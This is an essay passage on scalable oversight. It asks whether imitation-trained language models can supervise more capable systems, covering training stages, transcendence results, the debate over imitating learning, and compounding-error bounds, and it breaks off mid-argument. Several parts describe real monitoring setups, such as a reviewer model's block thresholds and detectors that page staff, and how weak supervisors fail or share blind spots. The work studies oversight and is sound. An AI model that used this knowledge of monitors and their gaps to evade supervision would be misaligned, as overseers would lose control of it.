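# Can language models trained by imitation supervise systems far more capable than themselves?

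## What is a steering agent, and what does imitation training teach a model?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models, and developers now also use them to score other models' answers, review their actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Scalable Oversight*, a reference entry on the AI safety research forum LessWrong, defines it as supervising AI outputs reliably even as the systems become smarter than people, and adds that groups of weaker AIs often supervise the stronger one.

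A steering agent is a model that supervises a more capable system. It sets the system's goals, judges what the system proposes and produces, supplies its training signal, and stops it when something goes wrong. One model can do all four jobs, though in practice people and programs usually share them.

### The four jobs

Suppose a company wants to replace its billing software. A strong coding system will write the new version, hundreds of thousands of lines, while a weaker model supervises.

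The company's instruction is a paragraph long. The steering agent has to turn it into goals the coding system can work on, specifying which customers move first, what counts as finished, and what must never happen, such as charging someone twice. An omission is hard to repair later because the agent will judge the work against the goals it wrote.

The agent judges the coding system's work more than once. Before any code exists, the coding system proposes a design, and the agent accepts it or sends it back. Weeks later, the agent receives the code with test results and the coding system's own summary. Even if all the tests pass, the software may still charge a customer twice in a rare case that no test covers.

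The developer can also record the agent's verdicts and use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a system's actions more likely the more reward they earn. A misjudgement that would otherwise give the company one bad module then changes the coding system, which learns over thousands of attempts to write more of whatever the agent overrates.

A steering agent also has to decide when to stop the system. Suppose that halfway through a run, the coding system starts rewriting the live customer database instead of the test copy. The agent has seconds to react, sees only the actions so far, and needs a switch that works. It also needs to avoid false alarms, because if it halts a week-long run every hour, the company will soon take the switch away.

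A steering agent is a separate model placed over another system, but earlier writers used "steering" in other senses. In Arbital's *The steering problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether someone with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. Max H's forum essay *Steering systems* used "steering system" for the capable system itself, which, given a set of available actions and a specification of outcomes, is better than a smart human at picking actions that lead to those outcomes. The chess program Stockfish is such a system within chess. A related term, "steering subsystem", refers to the parts of a mind or an AI system that give it its direction.

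Max H's essay sketches a planner built from separate parts. One predicts the results of actions, another proposes plans, and a third, possibly a neural network or even a person, scores the outcomes. Swapping in a better predictor or proposer can make the whole planner much more powerful without changing the scorer. A supervisor can end up in a similar position when the system it supervises is upgraded.

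### Next-token prediction as imitation

Text enters a language model in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to make the following sum as small as possible over its data:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | text so far)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.)

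The training loss doesn't depend on whether the people being imitated were right, which matters a good deal for supervision. Suppose 70% of human reviewers wrote "approve" on a certain kind of code change and 30% wrote "reject", and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes the two groups. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. A more confident model, with 0.9 on "approve", averages 0.76. The difference of 0.15 is the KL divergence between the reviewers' distribution and the model's, a measure of how far apart the two are. If the change contained a bug and the 30% were right, the best prediction would still be 0.7 for "approve".

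The model writes by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So if the model's probabilities match how often people choose each token at every step, its texts follow the same distribution as people's. In the example, it would approve the buggy change seven times in ten, as the reviewers did. A model that writes this way is therefore imitating people, except for errors in its predictions.

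Imitation learning is an older field, with roots in robotics and self-driving cars, in which a system learns to act from records of a demonstrator's actions. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to language models, treating the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the model as the rule for choosing actions. In these terms, training on the loss above is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's recorded action in each recorded situation.

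*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) adds two points to the definition. First, the learner sees the demonstrator's actions but never the reward, and it aims to earn about as much reward as the demonstrator does. Second, the demonstrator can be arbitrary, so it may perform badly even though the paper calls it the expert. A language model's demonstrators are everyone who wrote its training text, including both careful and careless reviewers, and the model has to infer from context whose writing it is continuing. A prompt that reads like the work of a careful reviewer should shift the model's predictions towards careful reviews.

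### From base model to finished system

Training a model only to predict the next token produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, calls these stages post-training and orders them as fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

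Fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains on instructions paired with good responses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early account, reports that performance improved significantly when the loss counted only the response tokens, which trains the model to answer requests rather than predict them.

Preference tuning starts from pairs of the model's own answers. People, or another model in their place, pick the preferred answer in each pair. In the classic version, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the score the reward model gives. The model has no demonstrations to copy, so it learns by trial which answers score well. The usual objective still ties it to imitation, because it subtracts from the expected reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from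 the fine-tuned model. Wulfmeier and colleagues say imitation still shapes this stage both through this penalty and because a model trained by imitation writes the first answers to be compared.

On checkable tasks, a program judges the model's attempt by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this is preferable where possible because noise from a reward model could swamp the training signal. Every task in Mellum2's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check, so its developers needed no reward model. They used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If two attempts in eight pass the tests, training makes whatever those two did more likely, even if no person has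 ever solved the problem that way. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on checkable rewards the dominant way to post-train models for reasoning.

On-policy distillation has also spread. In this technique, a student model writes, and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have used at every token. The student learns to match them, so this is also imitation, with a model as the demonstrator. Developers use it at different stages of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and finally merging them into one model by distillation. The recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain distillation ignores whether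 the student's answer is correct, which limits the student to the teacher's performance.

| Stage | What the model learns from, if the task is code | Does it imitate? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public code and the talk around it | Yes: everyone who wrote it |
| Fine-tuning | A request and a good solution | Yes: selected demonstrators |
| Preference tuning | Two of its own solutions and a choice between them | No, but a penalty holds it near the imitator |
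| Checkable tasks | Its own attempts and a test suite | No |
| Distillation | Its own attempts and a teacher's probabilities | Yes: another model |

Wulfmeier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most language model training builds on imitation. The models that developers use as supervisors in 2026 have usually also had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so an argument about pure imitators applies fully to base models and models fine-tuned only by imitation, but only partly to these supervisors. How much of the supervisors' ability comes from imitation is disputed.

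### Three kinds of capability gap

The capability gap is how much better the supervised system is than its supervisor at a given task. It varies by task, so the same two models can have a wide gap in cryptography and none in checking whether a summary is polite. A supervisor can also fall behind in different ways, which the size of the gap doesn't show.

Christiano's essay lists three reasons why human oversight breaks down as machines improve. There may be too many decisions, as there would be if a million people oversaw a billion or a trillion human-level machines. The decisions may come too fast, as if engineers had to watch over individual Google searches. Or the overseers may not understand the machines' reasoning, like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists.

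A supervisor can fall behind because the systems it reviews are too numerous or too fast. In the billing project, such a supervisor could assess any page of code but has time for only one page in fifty. Adding supervisors or checking a random sample would help. By contrast, a supervisor that knows less than the system may never have heard of the tax rule that a function implements, but it can judge the function once it has the rule. It lacks a source it can trust for the rule, and the most convenient source is often the system it is reviewing.

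The undergraduate has a more serious problem, which is being unable to follow the reasoning. Suppose the coding system claims that two payments can never collide, based on a long argument about the order of events across many machines. Even with unlimited time and every relevant document, the supervisor cannot tell whether the argument is sound. The line between being unable to follow an argument and merely knowing less is blurry, since ten years of study turn some undergraduates into physicists. "Cannot follow" therefore has to mean being unable to follow with the time and help available for the decision at hand.

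Replacing a person with a model closes much of the gap in speed. It may also narrow the gap in understanding, depending on the model and the task.

### Where models already supervise models

Models now do several of the four jobs in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that in some of the reinforcement learning behind recent OpenAI models, language models score transcripts of the work done by the model being trained, and those scores feed into its reward. *PaperGym* describes a common way to grade work that no program can check, in which a language model scores each response against a written list of criteria.

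Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a consumer product with an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

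The company was studying its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Even taken at face value, the result concerns attention, since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers presumably failed because they had stopped reading. A model does not tire of reading. The result is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer that reads everything but cannot understand it.

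OpenAI applies a similar idea inside its own training runs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

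The supervisor in such arrangements is often weaker than what it supervises, but not always. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer for the checks that Claude Code itself requests, with some exceptions. Sonnet models are less capable than the Opus and Fable models that may be doing the work. When the feature launched in March, Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the safeguards also appeared to run on a Sonnet model, Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the session's own model usually does the reviewing, so the supervisor is as capable as the model it supervises. OpenAI's token-level detectors are far simpler than the models they monitor, and test suites, which have no general ability, help train some of the strongest reasoning models. In distillation, the teacher is normally stronger than the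 student, at least in its own field. *PaperGym* uses a variant in which teacher and student are the same model but only the teacher sees the written criteria for a good response, so the teacher has more information but no more ability.

So a weaker supervisor can do useful work when the question is narrow enough. "Does this command delete something the user wanted to keep?" is easier to answer than "Is this billing system correct?" How well a test suite answers the second question depends on who wrote the tests.

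The billing project therefore raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first, about imitation, is whether a model that learned by copying people is competent, steady and safe enough to supervise anything, even a system no stronger than itself. The second, about weakness, is whether anything weaker can supervise something stronger. That question would remain even if the supervisor were the best human reviewer or a flawless copy of that person.

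## Can an imitator become more competent than the people it imitates?

A language model trained by imitation could do better than the people in its data, because it learns from a very large number of them and whoever runs it can choose how to turn its probabilities into text. *What Broke & Why* instead treats the demonstrator's skill as the ceiling for any model trained by imitation. That is true by definition if there is one demonstrator and the model copies everything exactly, including mistakes.

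### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose eleven people answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 60% of the time however many people vote.

A model trained on these people's answers learns how often they gave each one. If 60% of them answered correctly, it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6, and if it samples from those probabilities it does no better than any one of them. Operators can set a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities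 of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0.1 they become about 0.98 and 0.02. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always gives the most common answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues named the effect in *Transcendence* (2024) and worked out when it can occur. A model "transcends" its demonstrators if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They prove that this can't happen at temperature 1 if each demonstrator is equally likely to have produced any given example, because the model's expected reward is then the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. It can happen at low temperatures if the most common answer earns more on average than the best demonstrator does. The proof also covers a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but makes random mistakes, since the mistakes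 are spread across different answers and the right one remains the most common.

The team tested this on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the game records one character at a time. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. None of them was given the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strength settings, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

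At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on at any temperature.

By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, though in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably until one bad blunder, and that different players blunder in different places, so the vote removes the blunders.

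To explain why one model gained nothing, they suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes frequent slips, but that slips alone don't account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They support this with their finding that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cut-off. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models and only from positions that occur often enough to tally the moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

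So the gain was real, and it brought the models to a rating that many amateurs reach. The weakest Stockfish setting in the test was rated about 1550. The paper states that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

Lowering the temperature can also make a supervisor worse. The model in the earlier example approved a buggy code change seven times in ten. At a temperature near zero, it would approve the change every time, because most reviewers were wrong.

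### Combining what different people know

People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so voting does little to correct them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. They built a web of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then trained language models on paragraphs about the web written by simulated experts, each of which had a partly wrong copy of it.

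The first experiment repeated the averaging effect in an extreme form. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This worked because the experts' wrong answers were scattered at random over many alternatives, so the correct answer was usually the most common one even though only a fifth of the experts gave it.

The second effect, skill selection, occurs when people write mostly about what they know, and it doesn't require a favorable pattern of errors. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test drawn equally from both fields, each scores 60%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text on law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text on cryptography, a model that copies the mixture would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, without any change in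 temperature. If both had written equally about both fields, the model would score 60%.

Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is the average reward of a's answers to a question, g_a is the share of the text on that question that a wrote, and E is the average over test questions. In words, the people who answer a question better must also tend to write more of the text about it.

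In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the web. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. However, the team only tested settings in which experts mostly wrote about what they knew. Public text on software surely meets this condition in some areas but not in others. Few people write about payment clearing without having worked on it, but beginners ask and answer many questions about common programming languages.

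The hardest case is a question that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, while neither can say where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used only simple statistics on which names occur together. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score above 60%, since it could then look up the two facts in turn. The same models were nearly perfect on the single facts, so most of their errors came from combining them.

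These effects probably explain language models' most obvious advantage over individual people, which is breadth. No single reviewer on the billing project knows the tax rules of thirty countries, the payment network's message format and the quirks of the old database, but a model may provide useful information about all of them. It also reads far faster than a person, so it will find some faults on pages that a better reviewer didn't have time to read.

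Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out skill discovery. An imitator that selects and combines the best of what its demonstrators know still hasn't discovered anything that their knowledge, taken together, didn't already imply.

### Predicting a mistake and making one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text, which is what language models are trained to do, can take more ability than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models, and here means models of that kind.)

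His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To write a line, someone just picks two primes, such as 7,919 and 104,729, and multiplies them. A model that has seen only the product, 829,348,951, has to factor it to predict what comes next, and for large primes nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what happened, while a model that has read up to that point has to predict how the experiment came out. People also spend hours polishing texts that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

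Predicting errors is the most interesting case for supervision. To predict which mistake a person will make, an observer needs to know a lot about the person and the subject, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress, who can reproduce her character's errors accurately without being as error-prone as the character.

The argument shows that improving beyond the human level still lowers the training loss, but not how far a given network will improve. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT won't factor large numbers. A network that can't factor them will have a somewhat higher loss on lines that require it.

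Several readers objected that the post claims more than this. It calls the task "harder than being an actual human", and one critic replied that the comparison is meaningless without specifying how well the task must be done, since predicting text about as well as a person would is clearly not harder than being a person. A later review adds that the title is a claim about what the trained model is, while the arguments concern only what it is trained to do. Another commenter preferred to call such models simulators, because anyone can run one forward by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. These objections seem right, but they don't refute the modest conclusion that human authorship of the data puts no fixed cap on what a predictor might learn.

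Suppose a model has learned to predict which bugs a tired reviewer will overlook. To do this well, it may need some internal representation of the bugs. But if a developer asks it to continue a tired reviewer's report, the best continuation leaves the bugs out. The network can therefore have abilities that its text doesn't show, and those abilities don't make it a more useful supervisor.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider what one could safely get a model to predict if it really is a predictor. The user supplies a context, and the model predicts what would probably follow in a world where that context was real. If the context establishes that a careful expert spent months writing the report, the model should predict a better report. A user could describe circumstances better than any real reviewer has, and so get work that somebody could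 have done but no one has.

The method becomes unreliable when the user asks for something better than people could plausibly write. If the context implies a review of superhuman quality, a good predictor will infer that the author is probably an advanced AI system and predict what that system would write. Nobody knows what the imagined system is trying to achieve. So even though the network may be very capable on this view, a user can have some confidence only in output close to the best that people could produce under good conditions. The proposal rests on argument rather than experiment. It also assumes that the model is still a predictor, which is doubtful after heavy post-training.

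### Copying knowledge and copying learning

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues for a different kind of limit on imitators. He grants that language models have deep and broad knowledge, and attributes nearly all of it to imitation, but he thinks they cannot copy how people come to know things.

In the discussion under that post, he gives the example of a man called Joe. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning Joe does during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from the data. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory will learn category theory, along with the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar field.

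Byrnes would test for the difference by sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they had built new sciences. Humans have passed a similar test, since they developed writing, industry and calculus without anyone giving them training data for these. Byrnes expects today's language models to fail. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right.

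He put a smaller version to Cole Wyeth, who had proposed building safe advisers out of imitation learners. It concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself:

1. Train AlphaZero at chess by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
2. Train an ordinary neural network on the record of that improvement, using snapshots of AlphaZero at every rating from 0 to 2500.
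3. Freeze the network's weights, allow no self-play, and have it continue the improvement.

Byrnes feels strongly that the imitator could not reach an Elo rating of 3500. That would be a very large advance, since a player rated 1000 points below an opponent expects to score about 3 points in 1,000 games. Both sides agree that a network can easily copy AlphaZero at any one moment, but they disagree about whether it could copy the process that makes AlphaZero better.

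Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that Byrnes overestimates how hard it is to put search into a neural network. In Branwen's sketch, a language model writes out a Go board as a few hundred tokens, with an estimate of how good each move is. It then writes out the boards that would follow from its best moves and the best replies to them, and uses those boards to correct its first estimates. A context window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards. Training the model to predict the corrected estimates would improve its play, and the cycle could repeat.

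Byrnes didn't dispute that this might work. But in Gwern's scheme, the weights change because the model has looked ahead and found something better than its first guess, and the thought experiment rules out such changes. The scheme does show that a language model could be one part of a system that improves itself without a special search program around it, but it doesn't settle whether imitation alone would produce that improvement.

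Wyeth's answer depended on what counts as imitation learning. At first he agreed that the claim was "certainly false", taking it to be about current methods. But he said it would be true of future imitation learners, provided that the network could use the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and play about as many games. He argued that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human must learn too. If current models imitate people well for an hour but badly for a year, he considered that a fault in the imitation, which better algorithms could fix without changing the training objective.

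Byrnes doubts that any improvement in imitation will make a model more competent than the people it imitates. He adds that a model that also learns from its own results is no longer a pure imitator, so safety arguments that rely on pure imitation no longer apply to it.

#### Could a model learn a new subject from its context?

Much of this depends on how much a model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its context. Byrnes (2026) addresses this question in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He uses "continual learning" to mean permanently changing one's own parameters in order to act better later, as AlphaZero and human brains do.

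In the comments on that post, Byrnes proposes removing linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context and asking difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and a network has a fixed number of layers to work through such steps for each token it produces. The computation for each new token starts again from the bottom layer. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so she can later understand pages that baffled her at first.

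The main reply was that a model can reason in writing. It can work out a little, write it down, and read its own note when producing later tokens, so the number of layers doesn't limit the number of steps. It might also learn through reinforcement learning to write notes suited to its early layers. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook, and that a model which can't understand the textbook won't understand the notes either.

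This answer seems too quick, because some explanations are much easier to follow than others, and a model that could try many and notice which ones helped might get further than he allows. But nobody in the exchange could name a model that does this for an entire field.

Another commenter thought that the limit Byrnes described came from the network's architecture rather than from training by imitation. In a single pass, a network with D layers can carry out a number of learning steps at most proportional to D, however it was trained. A different kind of network trained by imitation might therefore escape the limit.

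Some experiments bear on this question, but they are hard to interpret. A commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network imitates the training history of a reinforcement learning agent and then, with its weights fixed, seems to improve at tasks by itself. Byrnes asked whether the network ever outscored the best play it had seen from the agent. The commenter conceded that the graph he had relied on did not show this. The network's score rose faster than the agent's, but the network had probably seen the agent's later, better play in training, so it could have improved quickly by copying that play, without having learned how to learn.

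Byrnes suggested a cleaner test, in which the training record ends well before the agent reaches its best play and the experimenter checks whether the imitator keeps improving. This is a version of the AlphaZero thought experiment that a small laboratory could afford, and a positive result would be strong evidence against his view.

No one had run his linear algebra experiment when he proposed it either, so the ceiling is a prediction. As evidence, he cites the billions of dollars companies spend on training data each year and reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is truly new. He also says models fail more often in odd, private codebases. Each of these has other explanations. For example, companies would pay for good data even if there were no ceiling.

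### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Most supervisor models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how AlphaZero improved than to copying. A ceiling on imitators' competence still matters for these models if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities they had already learned by imitation, but it has little bearing on them if the training adds new abilities.

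One way to tell whether reinforcement learning has given a model new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at the same problem. Suppose it succeeds in 1% of attempts. It looks incapable if it gets only one, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60% per attempt, the model becomes far more useful, but every solution it finds is one the base model could have found.

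Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 for the view that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds little. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained this way. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. Karan and Du used no additional training, but sampled from a base model in a way that favoured whole solutions to which the model gave high probability. On several tests, this came close to the results of reinforcement learning or beat them. Their method is similar to lowering the temperature, so part of what reinforcement learning does may be the same sharpening that helped the chess models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues adjusted a base model's internal activity at selected moments and closed much of the gap between it and a model trained to reason. They concluded that the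 base model already has the reasoning skills and learns from training when to use them.

Liu, Diao and colleagues found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The resulting model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. The starting model was small and had already been distilled from a stronger reasoner, so it was not purely an imitator of people. Still, the result suggests that the earlier findings may reflect short training runs rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

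All four papers are about a year old or more, and developers have since put more into reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's February post reasonably objected that its growing share of training should make Byrnes less sure that abilities come mostly from imitation. There is also no sharp line between adding an ability and drawing one out. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of an open problem, but a model that succeeds once in a trillion tries does not have the ability in any useful sense.

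A proof that nobody has written before can't be in the training data, so a new proof from today's models would show that the whole system had gone beyond the human record. It wouldn't show that imitation alone had, because these systems usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning, many attempts, and sometimes a program that checks each proof. When a commenter presented a new system of this kind as a sign that language models could teach themselves, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on Lean to decide which results were correct. Lean is a program that verifies formal proofs, and human mathematicians made progress for centuries without such a tool.

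Byrnes also distinguishes new results from new concepts. In March 2026 he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not yet come up with useful new ways of framing a subject. This claim is narrower than saying the models can't prove anything new, and it is harder to refute, since people may disagree for years about whether a concept was new or useful.

### What a supervisor gets from imitation

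A supervisor trained mainly by imitation could well be a better reviewer than most of the people it learned from. On the billing project, it should be good at catching faults that many reviewers know about but any one of them might miss through haste or bad luck. It should also be good at catching faults known only to specialists, if the specialists wrote about them. It will be weakest on faults that most reviewers would approve, and on anything that depends on ideas the coding system worked out during the project.

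The results on repeated attempts are less encouraging for supervision than for problem solving. When a program can check the answers, a model that is right once in a hundred tries is useful, because the program can pick out the correct answer. No such program can check a supervisor's verdicts (if one could, the company could use it instead of the supervisor). And when the only options are "accept" and "reject", even random guessing will produce the correct verdict within a few tries. A supervisor therefore needs to be right the first time, so reinforcement learning would still help even if it only brought out abilities the base model already had. Developers can provide that training for some kinds of judgement, for instance by planting bugs in code and rewarding the supervisor for finding them. It is much less clear how they would train it to judge whether a design is wise.

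The coding system, meanwhile, may be improving by trial and error, and if Byrnes is right, an imitator of people will fall further behind as it improves. The supervisor could catch up by imitating the coding system instead, since copying a snapshot of a stronger system is the easy part of the AlphaZero experiment. It would then understand the code better, but it would probably also have copied the blind spots that the company wanted it to find.

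## Does an imitator stay reliable over long tasks and in unfamiliar situations?

Supervising the billing project takes thousands of decisions, and each one affects what the steering agent sees next. If the agent rejects a sound design, the coding system submits a worse one for review. The people the agent learned from would have accepted the first design, so their records contain few reviews of anything like the second. The agent is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the project further from the agent's training data.

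Researchers working on self-driving cars encountered compounding error early, where one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Recordings of a good driver rarely show the road from its edge, so a car trained on them hasn't learned how to get back once it has drifted a little. Language models have a similar problem because everything a model writes becomes part of the text it continues. A review that already contains a blunder reads like the work of a careless reviewer, so an accurate predictor of human text may well continue it carelessly.

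### How fast mistakes can add up

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. An imitator disagrees with its demonstrator with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the demonstrator + εT²

Roughly, the imitator has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and after that it may get everything wrong for the rest of the task, which is up to T more steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1000, the extra loss is at most εT² = 1000. This bound is uninformative, because the total loss over 1000 steps can't exceed 1000 anyway.

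The bound is pessimistic, but some problems really do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula fits a string of yes-or-no answers in which the imitator works out each answer from its previous one. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. For the same ε and T, the formula gives about 284 mistakes. If someone corrected the previous answer every time, the imitator would make one mistake on average.

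The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It has the demonstrator label the situations that the imitator gets itself into:

1. Train the imitator on recordings of the demonstrator.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

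The bound on the extra cost then falls to about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, uTε is 1 in the example, so the bound is of order 1 instead of 1000.

The improvement depends on u being small, meaning the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a design can accept it the next day, but one who approves a command that deletes the only copy of the customer database can't repair the damage. In that case u may be close to T, and the improvement disappears. Also, ε is now the error of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) on all the situations gathered, including the strange ones, so it may be higher than before. The training method must do nearly as well as that policy on average over the rounds. The number of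 rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the demonstrator has to stay available throughout.

On-policy distillation applies the same idea by having a teacher model score every token that a student model writes. But when a model trains on existing text, nobody shows it how a person would have continued its own output.

### When imitation avoids the growth

For many years researchers took the T² bound as a reason to avoid plain behaviour cloning on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that the reason is weaker than it looked if training uses the log loss, the same loss that language models use. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

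extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the range of the total reward for the whole task, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. T does not appear. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 demonstrations, the extra cost is at most about 0.015, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a task, rather than at a single step. Until the first disagreement, the two have taken the same actions and seen the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them performs the task. If the imitator gets through 99% of the demonstrator's tasks without a disagreement, it also gets through 99% of its own without one.

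This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who start from a fixed error rate per step. An imitator that errs independently with probability 0.001 on each of 1000 steps will disagree with the demonstrator at least once in 63% of tasks, and the new result doesn't lower that figure at that error rate. Foster and colleagues show that training on enough demonstrations will lower it, and that the number needed doesn't have to grow with the task length T.

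Three conditions have to hold. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, rather than learning a separate rule for each. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly, a condition called realizability.

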